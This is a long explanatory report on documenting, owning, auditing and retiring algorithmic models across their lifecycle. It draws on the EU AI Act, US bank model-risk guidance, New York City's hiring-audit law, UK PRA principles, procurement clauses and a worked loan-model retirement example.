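The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

From then on, a provider must have a file of technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which cover much of what the auditor of the loan model would want to know in 2036. The file must set out the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system optimises for. It must also describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must contain all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so an auditor would have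 some names to look for.

The law requires much more than a typical model card contains. But the provider decides which design choices count as "key", and a general description of the data may satisfy the rule without mentioning that somebody dropped every applicant with no recorded income. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, providers also assess their own compliance, so outsiders may not read the file until something goes wrong.

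According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, the provider must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, regardless of when the last customer stops using it. Under a ten-year rule, DUO could have thrown away the file on its risk profile the year before journalists reported on the profile.

The ten-year rule covers the technical documentation, the provider's quality management records and the papers from any outside assessment. It does not mention the training data or the weights. A provider could therefore comply fully and still be unable to retrain the model.

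### One hiring tool, from the language model to the applicant

Suppose that in January 2028 a software vendor in Milan starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor rents a language model from a large AI developer, uses a free open-source program to extract text from CVs, and has bought a dataset of past hiring decisions to test the rankings. An employer in Lyon buys the tool.

The developer of the language model also has duties, because the Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). The developer must write technical documentation for the authorities, publish a summary of the training data, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand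 what it can and can't do. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to keep old versions of this documentation for ten years. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The vendor in Milan would still lack some of the information it needs, because a description of a general-purpose model doesn't show how well that model ranks accountants. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through this situation with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They turned the Act's requirements into a list of questions for the provider of a hiring system that uses somebody else's model. The provider is legally responsible, but they warn that it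 may be unable to get the technical evidence to show that it complies.

Under the Act, the vendor of a high-risk system must have a written contract with any company that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. The contract must specify the information, access and help that the vendor will get (European Commission, *Article 25*). The July amendments made a breach of this duty punishable. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the Act, puts the maximum for most such fines at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

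It's unclear how much the vendor would learn from such a contract. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the Act requires only that what the parties share reflect the state of the art and enable the provider to comply. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but nobody has to use them. Schnurr sees some merit in this flexibility, but worries that suppliers who find the duty unclear or excessive will refuse to serve high-risk customers. The paper comes from a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and is part of a series that had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, which could themselves receive requests for information.

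The contract rule also has gaps that matter to the vendor in Milan. The makers of the open-source text extractor are exempt. The rule's list of what a supplier might provide doesn't include datasets, so the company that sold the dataset of hiring decisions could argue that it isn't covered. If the vendor later adds an AI agent that looks up applicants' published work, the agent may call a search engine whose operator doesn't know it is being used in a hiring system. Schnurr thinks a written agreement would be particularly hard to get in such a case. The search engine wouldn't be exempt, because it is free to use but doesn't have an open-source licence.

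The employer in Lyon receives instructions for use, which must cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the data. The employer doesn't receive the technical file and has no right to it under these provisions. If the vendor had found that the tool does worse on applicants with career breaks and treated this as a limitation, the employer would learn about it. The employer probably wouldn't learn why the vendor had defined a good applicant as it did.

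Some information must also pass from the employer back to the vendor. The employer must monitor the tool and warn the vendor about risks, and the vendor must collect and analyse data on how the tool performs after sale. This could give developers of hiring software some of the feedback they now lack. The Commission is due to publish guidance on vendors' monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

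The European Commission's *Article 12* also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The employer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. An applicant who hears about a possible bias a year later may find that the record of how the tool scored them no longer exists.

That applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, and can complain to a national authority. But the employer can base its explanation only on the instructions and its own records.

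A vendor that sold only a CV parser might avoid most of this. The Act lets providers conclude that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk if, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task. The Act's examples of such tasks include turning unstructured text into structured data. Systems that profile people don't qualify. The provider has to document its reasoning and show it to an authority on request. A parser may look like a clerical aid, but in the example where it dropped jobs held before a career break, it caused the whole difference between the two groups.

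### When a customer becomes the provider

A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If only the name changes, a contract can allocate the duties differently. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would probably count as the provider of a high-risk hiring system and have to write its technical file, even though it didn't build the chatbot.

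The original provider must cooperate with the new one, and the July amendments specify that this includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a provider to tell the next organisation what the developers know. But trade secrets remain protected, so a provider can dispute how much it has to reveal.

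The original provider can also avoid the duty to hand anything over by clearly specifying that its system is not to become a high-risk one. One sentence in a chatbot's terms of use might be enough. If the employer ignored that sentence, it would have all the duties of a provider and no right to this help. It might still try to rely on the rule about written agreements with suppliers, to which the exception doesn't apply, but it is unclear how the two rules fit together.

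The exception is defensible, because the maker of a general chatbot can't prepare documents for every use a customer might think of, and customers at least learn from the warning that nobody has tested the product for hiring. But the exception will work badly if most providers include the warning routinely and customers ignore it.

### What authorities may demand, and from whom

The AI Act gives authorities much better access than most auditors have had. The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles the national authority to full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training and testing, where relevant and necessary for its work. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

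This order makes sense for a trained model, since the data usually reveal more than the code. But the right to see the data is only useful if the provider still has them. The article also doesn't mention the weights, although an authority might obtain them through its other powers.

The national authority may find that the hiring tool's fault lies in its language model, which the vendor in Milan knows little about. If the authority makes every appropriate effort to get information about the model and fails, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant, according to the online copy of the Act on SpringLex. This gives the authority, but not an employer or a private auditor, a way to get information from beyond the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described.

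If the developer of the language model sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would generally supervise that tool. The July amendments let the AI Office enter premises, copy records, order a company to retain data and documents, and ask staff for oral or written explanations. It can fine a company that refuses. With these powers, an investigator can question the developers in person if they still work at the company. The text refers to the people under inspection, their representatives and their staff, but not to former staff.

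Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the national authority when they need them for their work. Journalists, academics and auditors hired by the deployer have none of these powers.

### If the provider has closed

If the vendor in Milan goes bankrupt in 2031, the technical file should still exist, because the Act requires each member state to set conditions for keeping the documents available to authorities for the rest of the ten years. It doesn't specify who should store them, who pays, or what happens if a liquidator finds that the file was never complete. The rules on these points could differ between Italy and France.

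The arrangement benefits the authorities and gives the employer in Lyon no right to see the file. The employer also cannot get new instructions, report a fault to anyone or ask for the monitoring results. If it hires a firm to retrain the tool, that may count as a substantial modification and make the employer the provider. The employer would then need documentation of the original design, but the company required to supply it would no longer exist.

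The employer could protect itself by negotiating for a copy of the file when it buys the tool. The copy would also help an auditor in 2036 more than the statutory right of access, because the auditor wouldn't need to be a public authority to read it.

### Systems already in use

The Act largely exempts older systems. If a high-risk hiring tool was on the market before 2 December 2027, the new duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The amendments clarify that the exemption covers the type of system, not just the individual copy. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore still sell the same version in 2031 without a technical file. But providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which is why the Dutch inspectors gave that date for OxRec.

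The exemption exists partly because the files for some older models would be impossible to write. If the developers have left and kept no notes, nobody can document their reasoning, and a company forced to try might invent it. Public bodies will face this problem before 2030, and some may find it easier to replace a model than to explain it.

The exemption rewards providers for leaving a model as it is. Models that nobody has touched for years are the most likely to have drifted, and their developers are the most likely to have left. A vendor that redesigns its model to remove a bias may become subject to all the duties, while a competitor that never looked for the bias stays exempt. A general-purpose language model inside a vendor's tool has its own deadline, so the vendor might receive documents about the language model without having to write any about the tool.

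### American banks

Regulators have set detailed expectations for banks' use of models for longer than for almost anyone else's. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

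| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand its workings, limits and main assumptions | "Adequate", to help with continuity and repairs |
| Vendor models | Vendor should supply evidence about design and tests; bank should plan for losing the vendor | Bank should understand the design, data and performance, but may not get the code, data or method |
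| Checks | A review of each model at least once a year | Timing and depth depend on the model |
| Who checks | Detailed advice on keeping validators independent of developers | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |

The old text addressed the developer-user disconnect by advising banks to keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model in-house as possible, in case the contract ended or the vendor went out of business. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* omits this advice. A bank that follows it fully would still validate the loan model before using it, compare its predictions with repayments and keep an inventory of its models, but could have no plan for the vendor's closure.

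The new text also states that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying with it, though supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The 2011 text was also only guidance, but it led banks to invest substantially in documentation and regular validation, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. An auditor inside a bank could point to the 2011 text when a vendor or manager refused to supply something, but that argument is now weaker.

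The agencies say that they drew on 15 years of supervision, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. They also say that a small bank with a few simple models shouldn't need the same procedures as a very large one. Orrick reports that banks, especially small ones, had found that the old guidance was applied more rigidly than intended. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

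These are fair points. A bank can spend a great deal on files that nobody reads, and the Dutch probation service would have gained more from doing one calculation by hand than from more documentation. The new guidance also keeps the comparison of predictions with real outcomes, the check that depends least on the developers. But most of what it drops is material that nobody can recreate later. A bank that skips a validation this year can do it next year, but if it doesn't ask for a vendor's test results and the vendor closes, the results are probably lost.

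Two exclusions reduce its reach further. It no longer counts simple arithmetic or purely rule-based software as a model, so a formula like DUO's might fall outside it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves their control to each bank's general risk management. It therefore covers a conventional model that a bank uses to score loans, but not the language model that summarises the applicant's bank statements, even though the provider may withdraw that language model after little more than a year. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change, says that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

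Under both texts, the bank remains responsible for a model it didn't build, and neither binds the vendor. Reed and colleagues argue that a regulated firm should keep the main responsibility, but that regulation should also reach the developers and integrators who shape the risk, in proportion to what each knows and controls. Banking supervisors could achieve part of this indirectly if enough large banks refused to buy models that came without records. The 2011 guidance gave banks a common list of things to ask vendors for.

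### Hospital software

American health regulators put the duty directly on the software company. Hospitals have strong financial reasons to use patient-record software that the government has certified. In January 2024, the US health department's technology office published a rule that required software to show 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool supplied with it in order to be certified. These include the tool's developer and their contact details, the patients it is meant for, uses to avoid, the data it was trained on, and how well it performed in tests.

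For a model like Epic's sepsis predictor, the warning about scores in a patient's first hour would naturally go in the list of known limitations. The contact details would help the hospitals that said in a survey they weren't sure who had made their models. Some fields, such as those about outside validation, could be left empty, but the software had to show that the information was missing.

The rule is much weaker for tools from other companies. The certified software must give hospitals a place to record such a tool's attributes, but the company that made the tool doesn't have to supply them.

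In December 2025 the same office proposed to remove the requirement, as part of a broad reduction in certification rules intended to cut costs for software companies. The requirement stays in force unless a final rule removes it. The attributes are more likely to be read by someone on the hospital's safety team who has noticed that a model is missing cases and wants to know whom the developer tested it on. A doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to open a page about training data, so whether doctors read the attributes is a poor test of their value. If the requirement ended, companies that have already compiled the information could still provide it voluntarily, but a hospital with little bargaining power would find it harder to insist on getting it.

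### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The employer must have an independent auditor carry it out, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The central figure is the impact ratio, which compares each group's rate of success with that of the most successful group. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules define success as a score above the median:

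$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group above the median}}{\text{share of the highest group above the median}}$$

An auditor can calculate this without the weights, the training data or any contact with the developers, but needs real applicants' scores, sex, and race or ethnicity. The vendor often has the scores, and the employer may have the demographic data, if anyone does. The city doesn't accept demographic data guessed from applicants' names. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. Several employers can pool their records in one audit, which is convenient for a vendor with many customers, but the pooled result may hide a problem at one employer.

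Measuring at the median can also be misleading. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 600 people in A and 400 in B score above the median. The impact ratio for B is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 160 of them are from A and 40 from B, the ratio for interviews is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25, but the published audit would still show 0.67. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

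Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or outweigh the other criteria, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, has decided that it doesn't apply, or uses no such tool.

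The city's consumer and worker protection department could find out, but it has relied mainly on complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that a tool rejected them is unlikely to complain. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters never reached the department.

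## Keeping someone responsible for a model through its life

Laws like New York City's place duties on companies, but someone inside each company has to notice when a model needs attention and have the authority to act. The audit offices of Norway, the UK, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany describe how this goes wrong in their joint guide to auditing machine learning. According to the National Audit Office's summary of the guide, *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, a model's developers are almost never its owners within the organisation. Owners may not explain what they need, and developers often focus on a numerical measure of performance and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The model may then make routine work slower and more expensive. Public bodies without their own experts rely on outside firms and may take on a model without knowing how to maintain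 it.

In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom suggests a question for auditors to ask about a model built by consultants: "Is there a sustainable structure to maintain the model once the consultants leave?" The guide draws on audits of AI and other software projects. The British office said it had not yet seen many machine learning models used in government decisions, so some of its list was a forecast.

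*Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment* reports on 11 interviews with people who work on algorithms in the Dutch public sector. It found that policymakers, civil servants and subject experts were less involved than developers, who ended up making policy decisions they might lack the skills to make.

### Lists of models

Most of the other arrangements depend on an inventory of models, because nobody can look after a model they don't know about. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes such an inventory in detail in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) has since clarified that banks don't have to meet these expectations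 to get such models approved.

The inventory should cover every model a bank uses, is developing or has retired, including those it bought. Each entry should compare the model's intended use with its actual use, and give its known limitations, the latest validation findings and the names of the people responsible for validation. The entry for the loan model in the earlier examples would show its unplanned use for small businesses. The inventory should also show which models depend on one another.

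Keeping the list up to date takes staff time, and the list will miss models that nobody reports. Employees may not realise that a product they bought contains a model, or that a colleague's spreadsheet counts as one. A bank could find some of these by comparing the list with purchase records and network traffic to AI providers. The Prudential Regulation Authority also asks banks to consider covering complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, even if they don't count as models.

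Public registers, such as the Dutch one that lists OxRec, let outsiders see part of an organisation's inventory. On the register page of Reclassering Nederland (the Netherlands probation service), the three probation organisations repeat that the professional always makes the decision. A defence lawyer could learn from a register that a tool exists, but not that its software uses the wrong formula. A register also doesn't show how many models are missing from it. To find out, an auditor would have to compare it with each organisation's own inventory, which may be incomplete too.

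### An owner and a successor

Under SS1/23, a bank should record the owner, users and developers of every model. The owner is responsible for monitoring the model's performance, getting it validated and keeping its inventory entry accurate. Users are responsible for using the model only for its intended purpose and taking its known limitations into account. A senior manager is responsible for the whole system of controls, and the bank must include this in the manager's formal statement of responsibilities.

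The Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't list handing over to a successor among the owner's duties, so each bank needs its own rule. One option is to attach ownership to a job and make the owner's line manager responsible whenever the job is vacant. The new owner should accept the model in writing, preferably after working with the old one for a week or two, since Naur's compiler story suggests that documents alone would not be enough. During that time, the successor could try to explain several disputed loan decisions while the old owner listens. This would show what the successor doesn't yet understand while the old owner is still there to help.

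This takes two people's time, and it doesn't help if the owner leaves suddenly, so important models also need a deputy. An owner can also be responsible in name only. A manager who owns 80 models probably doesn't understand most of them, and one who can't stop a model without another department's consent has little control over it. An auditor could ask when the owner last restricted a model's use or refused a request for a new use.

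### Checks when software changes hands

A new owner also needs to know that the installed software does what the developers intended. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to verify the data that goes into a model, the code that does the calculations and the reports that come out. A simple way to do this is with reference cases, which are sample inputs that the developer supplies with the correct outputs. The new owner runs the inputs through the installed system and compares the results.

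For a short formula, the results should match exactly. A neural network may give slightly different results on different hardware, so the two sides need to agree on a tolerance. With a language model, the comparison has to use many answers to each prompt.

The cases should cover every route through the software. Suppose the loan software treats new and existing customers differently, has separate rules for employees and the self-employed, and handles missing incomes separately. That makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations, and each needs at least one case. With OxRec, a single case of someone detained for three months would have passed, because two mistakes cancelled out for that group.

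The check should also start from an ordinary application form, because the bank's system might send monthly incomes to a model trained on yearly ones. Every score could then be wrong even if the model's code had no errors. The check should end with what the employee sees on the screen, in case the software puts the right score in the wrong category.

All this might take a day or two while the developer is available, and software can repeat the check after each update. A match shows only that the bank gets the same results as the developer, who may have been wrong. If the developer has left without providing reference cases, the bank can save the model's current outputs and check that later versions reproduce them, but this would also preserve any mistake already in the software.

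### When to validate a model again

The Prudential Regulation Authority lets banks vary how often they validate and monitor a model, depending on how complex it is and how much damage it could do. Setting a fixed date for a check ensures that somebody looks at the model even if nothing seems wrong. But a model can become unsuitable the week after a check, so some events should also trigger a new one. These include a new law, a new kind of customer, a change in the input data, and a rise in the number of decisions that staff override.

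A bank can also order a check whenever results differ too much from predictions, but it has to decide how much is too much. If the model gives each of $n$ borrowers a probability $p$ of default, and borrowers default independently, the bank should expect $np$ defaults, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

A lender with 2,000 loans, each with a predicted default risk of 5%, expects 100 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 10. A trigger set two standard deviations above the prediction would go off at 120 defaults, or 6%. A small lender with 200 such loans expects 10 defaults, and its trigger would go off at 17, or 8.5%. Its default rate could be 60% higher than predicted without setting off the trigger. Lenders that use the same model could solve this by pooling their results.

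Borrowers don't default independently. A recession affects many of them at once, so it could set off the trigger even if the model still ranks applicants well. That would still be a good reason to check the model, since its predicted risks would be too low. A bank also has to wait a year to find out who defaults within a year.

Validation achieves little if nobody acts on it. SS1/23 therefore makes whoever approves a model responsible for ensuring that the bank carries out the validators' recommendations. The Prudential Regulation Authority met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss how to apply the SS1/23 principles to AI and machine learning (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

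### Contract terms

The owner of a bought model depends on the supplier's cooperation, which is easiest to get before signing the contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) gives public bodies a template. It grew out of terms the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018, according to the Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023). The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document rather than its official position.

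A supplier that accepts them must deliver technical documentation good enough for a third party to assess the system, including the reasons for the main design choices. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The supplier must make its staff available for interviews, including any developers who still work there. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the agreement.

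Several of the most useful clauses for a buyer whose supplier might disappear are optional, so a buyer in a hurry could easily leave them out. One requires the supplier to provide whatever the buyer needs to keep managing the system's risks after the contract ends. Another lets the buyer or a third party use the supplier's datasets to develop the system further. A third covers explanations of individual decisions and can include the source code and the reasons for choosing a particular model and its parameters. The supplier must hand over its datasets on request, but the parties can agree to exempt some or all of them.

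The terms on changes are weaker. After a substantial modification, the supplier must make updated documentation available but doesn't have to warn the buyer beforehand. A smaller change, such as a new filter on a hosted model, may not count as substantial. A buyer that relies on the model could negotiate 60 days' notice of any change that affects the output, and a period to run both versions on the same cases.

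Most of the supplier's duties end with the contract, although a public body may use the system for much longer. The clauses also leave matters such as intellectual property, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, as JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* points out.

A lighter version of the clauses covers systems that aren't high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expects most public purchases of AI to fall under this version, and notes that it has no default terms on audits, corrective action or registration. A buyer who starts from it would have to know these terms are missing in order to add them.

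### Escrow

The Commission's clauses don't provide for escrow, an arrangement in which an independent company holds a copy of the supplier's materials and releases it to the customer under agreed conditions, usually if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Software customers have long used escrow for source code. For a trained model, the deposit should also contain the weights, the training data and settings, the reference cases and any design notes.

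The customer usually pays the escrow company, and the supplier has to make a new deposit whenever it changes the model. Before relying on the deposit, the customer should pay somebody to rebuild the model from it. Otherwise the customer may not discover that a file is missing until after the supplier has closed. The contract must also give the customer the right to use and modify what it receives.

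Some materials can't go into escrow. A supplier may have no right to copy personal data or licensed datasets, and a vendor that rents a language model doesn't have its weights. Even if a small employer got the weights, it might not be able to afford the computers to run a very large model. Escrow is most practical for models like the bank's loan model, which is small and comes from a vendor that could fail.

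### The Dutch police's iTrechter

The Dutch police have some of these arrangements for iTrechter, software that searches sensor data for signs of crime. The data include number plates from motorway cameras. Specialists build profiles of suspicious behaviour, and when a vehicle matches one, it produces a "hit". Officers decide whether to follow it up.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined how a team that patrols major roads uses the system. Its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026) found that the police wholly or partly controlled most of the 48 risks it checked. The officers talked regularly with the people who built the profiles, so mistakes were corrected quickly. A prosecutor had to approve each profile in advance, and no profile could stay in use for more than a year.

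However, the police didn't record what became of this team's hits, so they couldn't tell how often officers had followed up a hit or how often that had led to anything. The team adjusted its profiles based on experience. The one-year limit stops a profile from continuing unnoticed, but without a record of results nobody can properly judge whether a similar one should replace it.

The police had also not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires. In answers to members of parliament, the Algemene Rekenkamer said that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. It was slightly less critical in its report, where it wrote that the police try to adjust a profile if they notice that it wrongly singles out a group, but they are less likely to notice this if they don't track the hits.

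Good contact between developers and users had kept the profiles current, but the software they ran on was outdated and had few administrators. In the worst case, it could break down beyond repair. The police had been planning to replace it for five years without success.

### Retiring a model nobody can vouch for

An organisation can set a rule that a model stays in use only as long as a named person will confirm, on recent evidence, that it is fit for its current purpose. If nobody will confirm this by a set date, the organisation switches the model off. The rule is likely to fail if there is nothing to use instead, because managers will keep extending the deadline. The organisation therefore needs a fallback, such as having staff make the decisions themselves, and should practise it. A bank could have its loan officers handle one week's applications a year without the model, though this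 would be slower and might lead to some worse decisions.

Suppose it is 2033 and the bank's loan model is seven years old. The vendor has closed, none of the developers can be found, and the model's last owner has retired without a successor. The bank has the weights, the software and a two-page model card, which gives an AUC of 0.76 in the vendor's tests. It also has a list of three data sources, one described only as "partner data". The training data are gone, and nobody knows which applicants the vendor left out.

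The bank appoints a new owner, forbids any new uses of the model and sets a three-month deadline. The owner looks at 6,000 loans from 2031. The model predicted that 300 of the borrowers would default within a year, but 420 did. With an AUC of 0.72 on these loans, the model still ranks applicants fairly well, but its predicted risks are too low. Recalibration could probably correct this.

The owner then builds a simple formula with four inputs from the bank's earlier repayment records and tests it on the same 6,000 loans. Its AUC is 0.71, so the old model ranks borrowers only slightly better than a formula the bank can fully explain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old model, because the bank had already used it to reject the applicants it scored as riskiest. Neither AUC measures how well the models would have ranked those applicants, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

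To find out, the bank could lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject. If it lent 5,000 euros each to 300 of them, and 15% defaulted without repaying anything, it would lose 225,000 euros, less whatever interest the others paid. The results would take a year, so the experiment could improve the next model but couldn't help the bank decide what to do by the deadline.

No test can show whether the vendor had permission to use the "partner data". The owner can search the bank's purchase file and ask the vendor's liquidator. If neither provides an answer, recalibrating the model or training it further from the old weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would still use what it learned from those data. The bank would have to train a model from scratch on data it knows it is allowed to use.

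| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Keep, and recalibrate if necessary | Recent results clearly better than a simple alternative, no unjustified differences between groups, lawful data sources, a good current reason for each input |
| Retrain from scratch | The inputs and the prediction target still make sense, and the bank has enough suitable data, but the weights are outdated or the original data are in doubt |
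| Replace with another method | The target or inputs are hard to defend, a simpler method does about as well, or the bank has too little data to retrain |

The bank should probably replace the model with the simple formula, provided that the formula also treats different groups fairly. The old model's small advantage isn't worth the uncertainty about its data. If the bank had found the papers for all three sources and the simple formula's AUC had been only 0.62, it could reasonably have recalibrated the old model and kept it for another year, since the developers' absence alone would not have been enough reason to give it up.

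Before switching, the bank should run the old model and the new formula on the same applications for a few weeks to see which applicants' results would change. It should also keep the old weights, the software and the records of past decisions for as long as the law allows, since a customer it refused in 2032 may still complain. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects retired models to stay in the inventory, partly because the reasons for retiring one can help the developers of the next. The new formula needs its own inventory entry, with an owner, reference cases and an explanation of why it uses those four inputs.
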